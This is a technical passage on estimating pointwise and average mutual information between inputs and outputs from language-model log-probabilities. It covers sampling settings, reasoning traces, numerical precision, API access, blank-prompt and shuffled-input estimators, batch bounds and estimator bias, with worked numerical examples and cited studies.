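The log-probabilities from a scoring run usually come from a different distribution than the one used to generate the output. Generators often sample at a temperature below one, which makes probable tokens more probable, and with top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For one small reasoning model from DeepSeek, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the recommended settings as temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. vLLM V1 reports log-probabilities from before any such adjustment, according to *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, a thread on vLLM's forum.

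The effect on the average can be large. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them. In the two-input example from the first section, with single-token outputs, this raises the frequency of the system's usual answer from 70% to 90.7%. If these outputs are scored with the unadjusted probabilities, their mean PMI is 0.482 nats. The MI is 0.253 nats for the system at temperature 1 and 0.551 nats for the system as it actually runs.

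The PMI of a particular text, such as "It opens at noon.", is the same whoever wrote it and at whatever temperature. Sampling settings do matter when estimating a generator's MI from its own probabilities. The simplest remedy is to sample at temperature 1 without top-p, as Qi and colleagues did when they compared sampling and scoring probabilities. Applying top-p to the scoring run is risky, because any token outside the kept set has a probability of zero, and one such token makes the log-probability of the whole text minus infinity.

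When the generator scores its own outputs, the evaluator can easily detect a mismatch of this kind by computing the entropy at each position, which is the probability-weighted average of −log p over all possible next tokens. For outputs sampled at temperature 1, the average log-probability per token should be close to minus the average entropy. Sampling at a lower temperature brings the average log-probability closer to zero.

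### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a trace of intermediate work before its answer. The probability of the answer y is therefore a sum over every trace z that the model could have written:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x, z).

Evaluators cannot sum over all the traces, so they may score the answer after one trace or none, which can give the wrong log-probability. Suppose 60% of the traces for an arithmetic question reach 12, and the model then answers "12" with probability 0.99. The other 40% reach another number, and the model then answers "12" with probability 0.01. The true probability of "12" is 0.598, and its log-probability is −0.514. An evaluator who used a single trace would get −0.010 or −4.605, depending on the trace.

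Sampling several traces helps if the evaluator averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. Averaging the log-probabilities instead would give −1.848 in this example, which is far too low. For long answers even the correct average is unstable. If an answer has log-probabilities of −40, −46, −51 and −55 after four traces, the first trace contributes more than 99% of the total probability. The estimate is −41.4, but it would have been about −47 if the evaluator had sampled another poor trace instead of the first.

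Scoring an answer without a reasoning trace measures how likely the model is to give it straight away. This may be worth knowing, but it differs from the answer's probability when the model reasons first. The prompt that Yuan and colleagues used for DeepSeek's distilled models ends with a marker that opens the reasoning section. An answer placed directly after that marker is scored as the start of a trace, so its first token gets a very low log-probability. The evaluator has to close the reasoning section before adding the answer.

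The unconditional term is also a problem, because a trace usually restates the question. If both runs include the same trace, the input adds almost nothing to it and the PMI is close to zero. If only the conditional run includes the trace, everything worked out in the trace is counted as coming from the input, and the score can be high merely because the trace ends by stating the answer. Treating the trace and the answer together as the output avoids summing over traces, since log p(z, y|x) can be computed in one ordinary run. But the score then mostly reflects the trace, which is often much longer than the answer, and it can't be computed when a service hides the trace. Using a separate scoring model that doesn't reason avoids these problems, provided it can judge the answer without working through the task.

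### Rounding errors and server load

Two runs with the same model and text can give slightly different log-probabilities. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order changes between requests because servers process requests in batches, and the best way to split up the calculation depends on the batch size. A text's log-probability can therefore vary with how many other people are using the server.

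Numerical precision strongly affects how much a computed log-probability varies between runs. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on two types of graphics processor, with two or four processors and three batch sizes. In one BF16 example, the probability of the same next token was 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in another, a difference of 0.065 nats in log-probability. With the 32-bit format FP32, the variation almost disappeared, but the runs took twice the memory and time. Storing the weights in BF16 and calculating in FP32 was nearly as stable and needed 34% less memory than using FP32 throughout.

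Differences between programs can be larger. Reinforcement learning researchers have measured them carefully, because one program usually generates the text and another does the training. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared two such programs running the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. The average difference per token was small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1 nat. Qi and colleagues found that the total difference over a response grew with the response's length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16, which also uses 16 bits but is more precise.

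Computed log-probabilities are least stable for improbable tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe the disagreement between training and inference as a shift in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and found that its typical size hardly depends on how probable the token is. However, the same shift changes the log-probability more when the token is less probable. By their formula, a shift of 0.1 changes the log-probability by 0.010 nats for a token with probability 0.9 and by 0.099 nats for one with probability 0.01. Output tokens tend to be less probable without the input, so the unconditional term should contribute more of the error. Yu and colleagues also found extreme shifts to be much more common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, than in a model that uses all of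 its parts for every token. A small rounding error can change which parts a token goes through.

If each token's error were independent and typically 0.03 nats in each run, the PMI of a 400-token output would be off by about 0.85 nats. That hardly matters in a mean over hundreds of outputs, but it could reverse the order of two outputs that are a nat apart. Scoring the same hundred pairs twice with different batch sizes shows how large the error is in practice. Both terms should come from the same program at the same precision, so the conditional term should not be taken from the log-probabilities a server reported during generation if the other term is computed elsewhere. Software can also remove the differences. The method in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) made the probabilities from two programs identical to the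 last bit, even though one used four processors and the other used one.

The final sum needs more precision than the model does. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers, so a log-probability of −401.3 becomes −402. If all the totals in a results file are whole numbers, this rounding is the likely cause. Converting the model's raw scores to FP32 before taking logarithms prevents it.

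### Getting log-probabilities for supplied text

Many commercial services return log-probabilities only for generated tokens, or not at all. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* describes log-probabilities for generated tokens as the OpenAI standard and those for prompt tokens as a vLLM extension. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested 710 model endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities for generated tokens, and these listed the 5 to 20 most probable tokens at each position.

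Scoring a supplied text requires an endpoint that continues plain text and can return the prompt with its log-probabilities, which NVIDIA calls a completions endpoint. OpenAI labelled its Completions interface "legacy" in 2023 and said it had no plans to release new models there. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* lists September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for three of the remaining models, including davinci-002. Log-probabilities for generated tokens are also becoming harder to get from OpenAI. The GPT-4.1 models, which returned them in Chauvin and colleagues' tests, will shut down on January 14, 2027, according to OpenAI's list of retirements.

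The dependable choice in late 2026 is therefore an open model on the evaluator's own machines or on a rented server. In vLLM, the setting `prompt_logprobs` returns the log-probability of each token in a supplied text. The vLLM forum thread *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* lists scoring completions as one of its uses. TorchRL, a reinforcement-learning library from PyTorch, returns separate log-probabilities for the prompt and the response, so the evaluator doesn't have to find where the response begins. LM-Polygraph's PMI measures work only with models loaded locally.

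Running the model locally also keeps it from changing. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected 37 probable changes beyond the usual fluctuation. Of these, 34 affected open models, which users might expect to stay the same. Anyone who has to use a commercial endpoint can score a few fixed texts in every session and check that their scores haven't changed.

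An evaluator can still score a supplied text through a service that returns log-probabilities only for generated tokens, if the service lets the evaluator write the beginning of the reply. The evaluator sends the input with the first few output tokens, requests one more token, looks up the actual next token in the list of alternatives, and repeats this for the whole output. This takes one request per token, and the token is often missing from the list. Chauvin and colleagues fill such gaps in their own data with the lowest log-probability listed, which is the highest value the missing token could have. Doing this for PMI would bias it downward, because gaps are more common without the input. If "opens" were missing from the list in the blank run and the lowest log-probability listed were −5.0, its PMI would fall from 6.4 to 4.6. Evaluators with no token probabilities can prompt a chat model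 for probabilities in words, as Woodrow and Piech do.

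## Estimating the log-probability without the input

The unconditional term is the logarithm of an average over inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs:

p(y) = Σ p(x′) p(y|x′),

where x′ runs over all the inputs. The result depends on which inputs the evaluator has in mind. "It opens at noon." is a fairly common reply in a log of questions to a museum and a rare one in a log of questions to a general chatbot, so the same reply to the same question has a lower PMI in the museum's log. A PMI score means little until the evaluator states the distribution of inputs behind it.

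A blank prompt gives the output's probability after an empty input, which may never occur in the dataset, rather than this average. Suppose the two-input system from the first section responds to an empty input with "Please enter a question" 97% of the time, and with a, b and g 1% of the time each. With the blank prompt, the PMI after input 1 is 4.25 nats for a, 3.00 for g and 2.30 for b. The true values are 0.56, 0 and −1.39. The ranking is the same, but the generic reply g no longer scores zero, and b, which belongs to the other input, has a high score.

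With longer outputs the estimates can be much further apart. Take an output with these invented log-probabilities:

| Text before the output | Log-probability of the output |
|---|---|
| Its own input | −40 |
| Input 2 | −95 |
| Input 3 | −90 |
| Input 4 | −60 |
| Input 5 | −110 |
| Blank prompt | −85 |

The same six numbers can produce four different scores:

| Estimate of the unconditional term | Value | PMI |
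|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | −85 | 45 |
| Average probability over the four other inputs | −61.4 | 21.4 |
| Average probability over all five inputs | −41.6 | 1.61 |
| Average of the four other log-probabilities | −88.75 | 48.75 |

The last row is a mistake. Researchers use the other three, and all of them publish the result as PMI or MI.

### Blank prompts

A blank prompt can be the start-of-text token alone, a chat template with the user's message left empty, or a full set of instructions with a placeholder for the input, such as GEM's "Not Available". With the start token alone, the model estimates how often a document begins with the output, and few documents begin with the answer to a question. The chat template marks the text as a reply, but a chat-tuned model will probably respond to an empty message with a greeting or a request for more detail, so most real answers get a low probability.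 A prompt with a placeholder keeps the instructions, so in GEM's case the model can still predict that a review of a research paper comes next.

Oyama and colleagues distinguish two averages that the empty-prompt score might approximate. The reference marginal averages over the prompts in the dataset, as the definition of PMI requires. The model marginal averages over the prompts that the model itself would produce. They treat the empty-prompt score as a practical proxy for the model marginal, but do not compute that average.

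The choice of blank should matter most at the start of an output. In both runs, the model predicts each later token using the earlier ones, so by the second paragraph of a review about protein folding, it can predict the vocabulary from the review itself. A table of PMI by token, like the one in the previous section, shows how much of a score comes from the first few words.

*Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares six blank prompts for use in a text-generation method. At each step, the method raises the scores of tokens that are more probable in context than after a blank prompt. The paper tests the method on 500 WikiText passages, using MAUVE to measure how closely the generated text resembles human text, and on 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

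| Blank | WikiText, MAUVE | GSM8K, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 17.30 | 74.2 |
| Padding token | 18.90 | 74.6 |
| The word "the" | 19.77 | 77.4 |
| A new line | 17.80 | 75.2 |
| "Answer:" | 14.11 | 77.2 |
| Average of neutral blanks | 19.73 | 76.0 |

No single blank was best on every task and measure. "Answer:" was nearly the best for mathematics but the worst for resemblance to human text. The word "the" has the best score in both columns here, but the padding token did better on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, and the average of neutral blanks produced the least repetition. Ding and colleagues kept the start token because it is simple and favours no particular task. In their software, an empty string gives the same result as the start token, but it is worth checking whether this holds in any other program.

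This is indirect evidence about scoring, because the method subtracts the same list of blank-prompt scores at every step, whereas the unconditional term of PMI depends on the output's earlier tokens. The best and worst GSM8K results also differ by only 16 problems, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### A short domain premise

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) replaces the blank with a few words that indicate what kind of text should follow. The paper covers multiple-choice questions, where a model scores each option and picks the highest. One question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The correct option, "Whirlpool bath", shares probability with "Bathtub", "A bathtub" and other wordings that aren't on the list, so, like the answers with four wordings in the first section, it can lose to a worse option.

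They call this surface form competition. In another example, GPT-3 had to complete "The bar closed because". The answer "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although they explain the closing equally well.

Subtracting log p(y) should remove such differences, but Holtzman and colleagues found that their estimates of it "vary wildly". GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no training in judging excerpts without their context, and many of the answers are very rare on the web. They therefore used the score

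log p(y|x) − log p(y|premise),

which they call domain-conditional PMI. The premise is usually the end of the prompt. For "The bar closed because" it is "because", and for the bath question it is "? the answer is:". OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had done something similar with "A:" on three datasets.

Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, domain-conditional PMI had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the 16 test sets, depending on the model. The gain was large on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where the largest GPT-3 got 33.2% right when answers were ranked by probability, 43.8% by average log-probability per token and 58.0% by domain-conditional PMI.

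Domain-conditional PMI did badly on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage. The largest GPT-3 scored 77.2% by average log-probability and 53.5% by domain-conditional PMI. Holtzman and colleagues point out that the wrong continuations are often on topic but strange in themselves. A strange text has a low probability with or without the passage, so subtracting its log-probability without the passage removes the evidence against it.

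Competition between wordings may not be the whole reason for the gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing the questions in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, so that the model scored the same text after each option. Different wordings no longer competed, and the unconditional term cancelled out. Choosing by probability should then have become more accurate, but it did at only four of the eight model sizes. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while domain-conditional PMI reached 89.2% on the original questions. They suggest that the reversed questions were less naturally worded.

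Later comparisons support a domain premise for some tasks and not others. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compared four ways of adjusting answer probabilities on 15 base models. With "Answer:" as the premise, PMI was the most accurate method for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, 10 on ARC-Challenge and 8 on CommonsenseQA. It was not the most accurate for any model on HellaSwag or ARC-Easy, two of the datasets where Holtzman and colleagues had also found it weak. *OLMES* adopted PMI for the first three datasets only, as did *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025).

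More recent results are less favourable to PMI. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) looked for test settings that track a model's progress during training. They compared PMI with unadjusted log-probability and with log-probability per character. On models with 2 billion parameters, PMI won only 18% of its comparisons on how steadily scores rose with training. It won 66% on how clearly the best model stood out from chance, but this fell to 17% on three larger models. They prefer log-probability per character, though they call the differences between small and large models suggestive because they tested only three large ones.

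PMI also had little effect on the average result for a model that answers questions about pictures, changing it by between +0.5 and −1.95 points in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026). It improved results when the correct option was the shorter one and worsened them when the correct option was the longer one.

These tests all measure whether the correct option scores highest, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a long output is specific to its input. They do show that a premise needs checking on the task at hand. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) describes an easy mistake, in which its first neutral prompt left out the menu of options as well as the question. The resulting probabilities were wrong for the task, because the model's preferences among the options depended on the menu and on how many options it listed.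 The run without the input should generally keep everything else in the prompt. The scoring rule also affected the results in that study, where three rules agreed on the chosen option only about 60% of the time.

If the outputs come from a short list of labels, an evaluator can avoid prompts and count how often each label occurs in the dataset. The 0.05% for PUSH in the first section came from such a count. Counting needs enough data to estimate how often the rare labels occur. The result also may not be comparable with the conditional term, because a scoring model may divide its probability for "yes" among "Yes", "yes." and other spellings that the count treats as one.

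Woodrow and Piech asked a chat model to estimate how common each label was. A model may be able to estimate roughly how often people write "push" but not how often they give it as an answer in a particular word-association experiment, so the prompt included four input-output pairs from the dataset and a random selection of label names. These estimates were still the main source of error on two of the three datasets.

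### Shuffled inputs

A shuffled-input estimate follows the definition of p(y) more closely. The evaluator draws K other inputs at random from the dataset, computes the output's probability given each one, and averages the results. Oyama and colleagues did this by shuffling all the prompts ten times so that no prompt was paired with its own response. They used the same ten shuffles for every model, so chance differences between shuffles could not favour one model's prompts over another's.

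As with reasoning traces, the averaging has to come before the logarithm. To keep the probabilities large enough to store, the code first subtracts the largest log-probability and then adds it back:

```
def log_mean_prob(logps):
    top = max(logps)
    return top + log(sum(exp(l - top) for l in logps) / len(logps))
```

In the five-input example, subtracting −60 from the other inputs' log-probabilities leaves −35, −30, 0 and −50. The exponential of 0 is 1 and the other three exponentials are below 10⁻¹², so the average is 0.25. The unconditional term is −60 + log 0.25, or −61.4, and the PMI is 21.4.

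Averaging the four log-probabilities gives −88.75 and a PMI of 48.75, which is 27 nats higher than the correct estimate from these inputs. The average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so this mistake cannot lower the PMI and nearly always raises it. The result is a fair measure of how much more likely the text is under the matched input than under a typical wrong one, but it isn't PMI, and its average doesn't estimate MI.

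The correct estimate depends almost entirely on input 4, as the estimate in the previous section did on one of the four reasoning traces. Without input 4, the unconditional term would be −91.1 and the PMI 51.1. Input 4 might be a rewording of the matched question, or a question with the same answer. The log-probabilities of long texts easily differ by more than 10 nats from one prompt to another, and 10 nats is a factor of about 22,000 in probability. The logarithm of the average probability is therefore close to the highest log-probability minus log K.

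This makes a small number of shuffles unreliable. Suppose the output has a log-probability of −40 given its matched input, which is too rare to affect the average. One input in a thousand is similar enough to give −60, and all the others give −90. The true unconditional term is then −60 − log 1000, or −66.9, and the PMI is 26.9. The probability estimated from ten random inputs is correct on average over many draws, but 99% of draws will include no similar input, and the PMI will come out as 50 instead of 26.9. In most of the remaining draws it will be 22.3.

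An evaluator can check for this problem by recomputing each score without the input that contributed most. If many scores change by more than a few nats, the estimate needs more inputs, and it may still be unstable after they are added.

Duplicates have the opposite effect. If input 4 were an exact copy of the matched input, it would also give −40, and the PMI would fall to log 4, or 1.39 nats, however well the output answered the question. The evaluator should keep copies in the average if the dataset reflects how often people ask each question, and remove them if they are accidents of data collection.

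The evaluator can also choose where the other inputs come from. If they are all questions about museums, the score becomes a conditional PMI given that topic.

### How far blank and shuffled estimates agree

Oyama and colleagues compared the two estimates on 26 open models and 9,691 prompt-response pairs from Tulu 3, a training dataset for chat models. For each model, they computed the mean PMI once with an empty user message and once with the ten shuffles. They raised the lowest 2% of log-probabilities to a common minimum to limit the influence of extreme values. Across the models, the two means had a Pearson correlation of 0.806 and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.690.

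They conclude that an empty prompt is a practical substitute when comparing models, but warn that the two methods may give different values. A Pearson correlation of 0.806 means that one estimate accounts for about 65% of the variance in the other, so many models could still rank differently under the two methods. Both estimates also contain the same conditional term, which guaranteed some agreement. The models were not very diverse either, since 20 of the 26 are versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 or 3.1.

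The comparison also concerns averages over thousands of pairs, so it is weak evidence that the two methods would rank single outputs alike. With only ten shuffles, the shuffled estimate may itself be far from the true average, so a low correlation would not have shown which method was wrong.

### Averaging over a batch that includes the matched input

Another estimator computes an output's probability given each input in a batch, including its own, and averages these probabilities. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) uses it to check during training whether a model's reasoning still depends on its prompt.

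Including the matched input puts a ceiling on the score. With N inputs in the batch, the estimate of p(y) is

(1/N) [p(y|x₁) + p(y|x₂) + … + p(y|x_N)].

One of these terms is p(y|x), the probability after the matched input, and none of them is negative. The average is therefore at least p(y|x)/N. Subtracting its logarithm from log p(y|x) gives

estimated PMI ≤ log p(y|x) − log [p(y|x)/N] = log N.

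The PMI is exactly log N − log(1 + S), where N is the number of inputs and S is the sum of the text's probabilities given each of the other inputs, divided by its probability given the matched input. In the five-input example, S is about two billionths, so the PMI equals log 5 (about 1.61 nats) to eight decimal places.

Once outputs are long, most reach the ceiling and the score no longer distinguishes between them. If the output's log-probability given input 4 had been −45 instead of −60, the output would have been far less specific to its own input. The PMI would have fallen from 21.4 to 6.4 with the matched input left out, but only from 1.609 to 1.603 with it included.

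The ceiling rises slowly with batch size, from 4.2 nats for 64 inputs to 9.2 for 10,000. With an empty prompt, Oyama and colleagues measured a mean PMI of 97.3 nats for one Tulu 3 model on 10,000 pairs, more than ten times the ceiling for a batch average over the same pairs. In one version of the score, Wang and colleagues also divide by the number of tokens, so the ceiling falls as the text gets longer. With 64 prompts, a 200-token reasoning trace can score at most 0.021 nats per token and a 400-token trace at most half that, even if both identify their prompts perfectly.

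Whether the ceiling is an error depends on the distribution of inputs. If the five inputs in the example are the only ones that can occur, and they are equally likely, then 1.61 nats is correct. It equals the −log p(x) limit from the first section, which is reached because the output identifies its input completely. The estimate of 21.4 nats is then too high, because it exceeds that limit.

If the five are a sample from a larger population, the batch average gives the matched input a weight of 1/5 when its weight should be p(x). An evaluator who knows p(x), even roughly, can correct this:

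p(y) ≈ p(x) p(y|x) + [1 − p(x)] × (average over other inputs).

With a million equally likely inputs, p(x) is one in a million, so the logarithm of the first term is −40 − 13.8 = −53.8. This is far above −61.4, the logarithm of the average over the other inputs, so the PMI is 13.8. Leaving out the matched input is harmless only when its contribution is small, which for a very specific output requires an extremely rare input. Free-form prompts are often rare enough, unlike questions from a fixed list.

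### Lower and upper bounds

The batch average has a close relative in machine learning. In 2018 van den Oord and colleagues trained networks to pick out an item's true partner from a set of candidates and used the result to estimate MI. For outputs and inputs, the task is to guess which of N equally likely inputs produced a given output. The probability of the correct input is

p(y|x) / [p(y|x₁) + … + p(y|x_N)],

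and the batch estimate of PMI is the logarithm of this probability plus log N. Certainty about the correct input gives log N. If the output is equally probable after every input, the probability is 1/N and the score is zero.

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair et al., 2019) contains the first proof that the average of this score over random batches cannot exceed the true MI. The proof works for any way of scoring the pairs, so the bound holds even if the scoring model's probabilities are wrong, although a poor model makes it lower. This guarantee is the main reason to include the matched input.

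Poole and colleagues also show that leaving out the matched input gives an estimate that is, on average, an upper bound on the MI. This requires exact conditional probabilities, so the generator has to score its own outputs, sampled at temperature 1. With a separate scoring model, the average estimate can be above or below the MI.

In the two-input system, a batch of two inputs drawn at random contains the same input twice half the time, and both estimates are then zero. When the inputs differ, the estimate that includes the matched input averages 0.253 nats and the one that leaves it out averages 1.168. Over all batches, the averages are 0.127 and 0.584, which bound the true MI of 0.253 from below and above. Larger batches bring the bounds closer together. Both estimates use the same log-probabilities, so reporting both requires no extra model runs. For long outputs, however, the bounds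 can be too far apart to be of much use, as they were in the five-input example.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that a lower bound on MI computed from N samples, whatever its formula, cannot exceed about 2 log N + 5 nats if it has to hold with high confidence for every possible distribution. For 10,000 pairs this limit is 23.4 nats, and guaranteeing an MI of 45 nats would take at least 485 million pairs. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) derives a similar limit, stated as a required sample size that grows exponentially with the MI.

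The limit is about 2 log N because an evaluator who draws N inputs can't rule out a population of only N² equally likely inputs, even if all N are different. Such a population would produce N different inputs about 60% of the time. With N² inputs, the MI is at most log N², or 2 log N. Knowing the conditional probabilities exactly doesn't help, because the evaluator still doesn't know how many inputs there are.

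McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee. They write MI as the difference between two entropies, the average of −log p(y) and the average of −log p(y|x), and fit a separate model to estimate each. In their experiments on artificial data with known MI, this estimate was more accurate than the lower bounds then in use.

To estimate the unconditional term, one could train a copy of the scoring model on the dataset's outputs without their inputs. Mean PMI with a blank prompt is calculated the same way, but the blank-prompt model has not been fitted to those outputs. The worse it fits them, the higher the mean PMI.

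### Which estimator to use

The choice depends on what the score is for and how many times the evaluator can run the scoring model. The table lists the number of runs needed beyond the one for the conditional term.

| Purpose | Unconditional term | Extra runs per output |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems on the same references | None, because it cancels | 0 |
| Choosing between short answers | Domain premise, checked on questions with known answers | 1, or 1 per distinct answer |
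| Comparing models or systems on a large dataset | Blank input with the rest of the prompt unchanged | 1 |
| Scoring single outputs against a stated set of inputs | K shuffled inputs | K |
| Exact PMI when the dataset contains every possible input | Average over all N inputs | N − 1 |
| A cautious lower bound on MI | Batch average that includes the matched input | Batch size − 1 |

For 1,000 pairs, the conditional term takes 1,000 model runs, and a blank prompt adds another 1,000. Ten shuffles add 10,000 runs, and scoring every output after every input adds 999,000. Splitting the dataset into batches of 50 reduces the 999,000 to 49,000 but lowers the ceiling on the score from 6.9 nats to 3.9. Blank-prompt runs are shorter because they contain no input. When inputs are long, software that processes each input once and reuses the result for every output avoids much of the computation in the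 methods that need more runs.

For a large evaluation, it is sensible to score every output with a blank prompt, then rescore 100 random outputs from each system after each of 50 other inputs, using the same 50 for all systems. This adds 5,000 runs per system. If the rescoring changes the ranking of the systems, the blank prompt is unreliable for that dataset, and the evaluator should rescore more outputs with other inputs. With any published score, evaluators should report the estimator, the wording of the blank prompt or the number of other inputs, and the set from which those inputs came.

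## Averaging the scores over a dataset

Mean PMI would be a sound estimate of MI if the scoring model's probabilities were exact. In practice, errors in the conditional term lower the mean and errors in the unconditional term raise it, and a larger dataset doesn't remove either error.

### What the mean estimates

Let q be the true distribution of the inputs and outputs, and p the scoring model's distribution. The KL divergence of q from p is the average of log q(y) − log p(y) over outputs y drawn from q.

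Adding and subtracting the true log-probabilities splits the estimated PMI of any pair into three parts:

log p(y|x) − log p(y) = [log q(y|x) − log q(y)] − [log q(y|x) − log p(y|x)] + [log q(y) − log p(y)].

The first bracket is the true PMI, and its average over pairs from q is the MI. The other two brackets average to KL divergences, which gives the formula already used to compare scoring models:

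expected mean PMI = MI − conditional divergence + unconditional divergence.

The conditional divergence is the KL divergence of q(y|x) from p(y|x), averaged over inputs. The unconditional divergence is the KL divergence of q(y) from p(y), where p(y) may come from a blank prompt. Either divergence can be larger, so mean PMI is in general neither an upper nor a lower bound on MI. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and points out that the estimate gives no bound.

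The two-input example from the first section shows both effects. Suppose the scoring model knows the conditional probabilities exactly but gives a, b and g unconditional probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 instead of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. After input 1, the PMI is then log(0.7/0.2) = 1.253 for a, −0.693 for b and −1.099 for g. The average is

0.7 × 1.253 + 0.1 × (−0.693) + 0.2 × (−1.099) = 0.588 nats,

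although the MI is 0.253. The excess of 0.335 is the unconditional divergence, 0.4 log 2 + 0.4 log 2 + 0.2 log(1/3). The table adds the overconfident model from the same earlier comparison, which squares the conditional probabilities and rescales them.

| Conditional term | Unconditional term | Conditional divergence | Unconditional divergence | Mean PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.253 |
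| Exact | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0 | 0.335 | 0.588 |
| Overconfident | Exact | 0.186 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Overconfident | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.186 | 0.335 | 0.402 |

When a generator scores its own unaltered samples, the conditional divergence is zero, so any error in the unconditional term makes the mean too high. Poole and colleagues present the mean as an upper bound on MI and credit the bound to a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov. If the samples are altered, the mean can fall below the MI. In the earlier example of sampling at temperature 0.5, the mean was 0.482 and the MI was 0.551, because the conditional divergence (0.131) exceeded the unconditional divergence (0.062).

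The formula also helps explain why GEM scored Claude 3 Opus's reviews at 60.9 nats with the small Llama model and 25.8 with the large one. The MI is the same in both cases, so, sampling error aside, at least one score must be more than 17 nats from the true value. Compared with the large model, the small one presumably predicts the references worse with the candidate in the prompt, which lowers its mean score. But its unconditional predictions must be worse by a larger margin, which raises the mean by more.

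### Is the mean unbiased?

Xu and colleagues describe PMI as an "unbiased estimator" of MI. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many random datasets equals the quantity it estimates. PMI is unbiased when the probabilities are exact, even for a dataset of one pair. But GEM uses a language model's estimates of both probabilities, so its bias is the unconditional divergence minus the conditional one. A larger dataset doesn't remove this bias. With the wrong unconditional probabilities above, the average over ten million pairs would be very close to 0.588 instead of the true MI.

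Xu and colleagues' proof about ranking candidates doesn't need the mean to be unbiased, because the unconditional term cancels. It assumes only that the conditional divergence is below ε for every response by the better candidate, which they call a strong assumption. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so an average error of 0.1 nats per token comes to 30 nats for a 300-token reference. The best and worst systems in their main comparison were only 11.0 nats apart. The ranking may still be right, but the proof wouldn't guarantee it with an ε that large.

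### Usable information

Another response to the bias is to change what the average is meant to measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define V-information, or usable information, relative to a chosen set of predictive models, V. It is the highest average log-probability that any model in V can assign to the outputs given the inputs, minus the highest that any model in V can assign without them. If V contains every possible model, the V-information equals the MI.

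Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high MI with the sender's plans, since a reader with unlimited computation could decode them, but they contain almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the code. Decoding the messages creates usable information, though by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase their MI with the plans.

Similarly, rewriting a candidate can increase the information that a particular scoring model can use, but not the true MI. Reviews written in clearer language might therefore get a higher mean PMI with no new content. Usable information also depends on direction, since predicting y from x can be much easier than predicting x from y.

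Usable information is never negative if V meets a condition that Xu, Zhao and colleagues call optional ignorance. Whenever a model in V can make a prediction, V must also contain a model that makes that prediction whatever the input is. The best model with inputs can't do worse than the best model without them, because V includes models that ignore the input.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned the definition into a procedure for classification datasets. They fine-tune one copy of a model on inputs and labels, and another on the same labels with an empty string as the input. For an example that neither copy saw in training, the pointwise V-information is the difference between the two copies' log-probabilities for the label. Its average over such examples estimates the usable information.

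The score for a single example can be negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative score as a sign that the model would predict better by ignoring the input. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, the lowest score that Ethayarajh and colleagues list is −4.6 bits (−3.2 nats), for "Wash you!" with the label "no". Some of the lowest-scoring examples had wrong labels.

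A frozen language model with a blank prompt doesn't measure usable information in this sense, because nobody has fitted it to the outputs either with or without their inputs. In the two-input example, fitting the run without inputs would remove the excess by replacing 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with the true 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Without that fitting, the average can also be negative, as it was for the system with swapped answers (−0.914 nats). Without any assumptions, the average measures how much the inputs improve this model's predictions of these outputs compared with its predictions after this blank prompt.

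Fine-tuning creates another problem, because training for too long can lower the estimate of usable information. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the training data, the estimate was at its lowest for every model, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had begun assigning lower probabilities to the correct labels well before they began making more errors.

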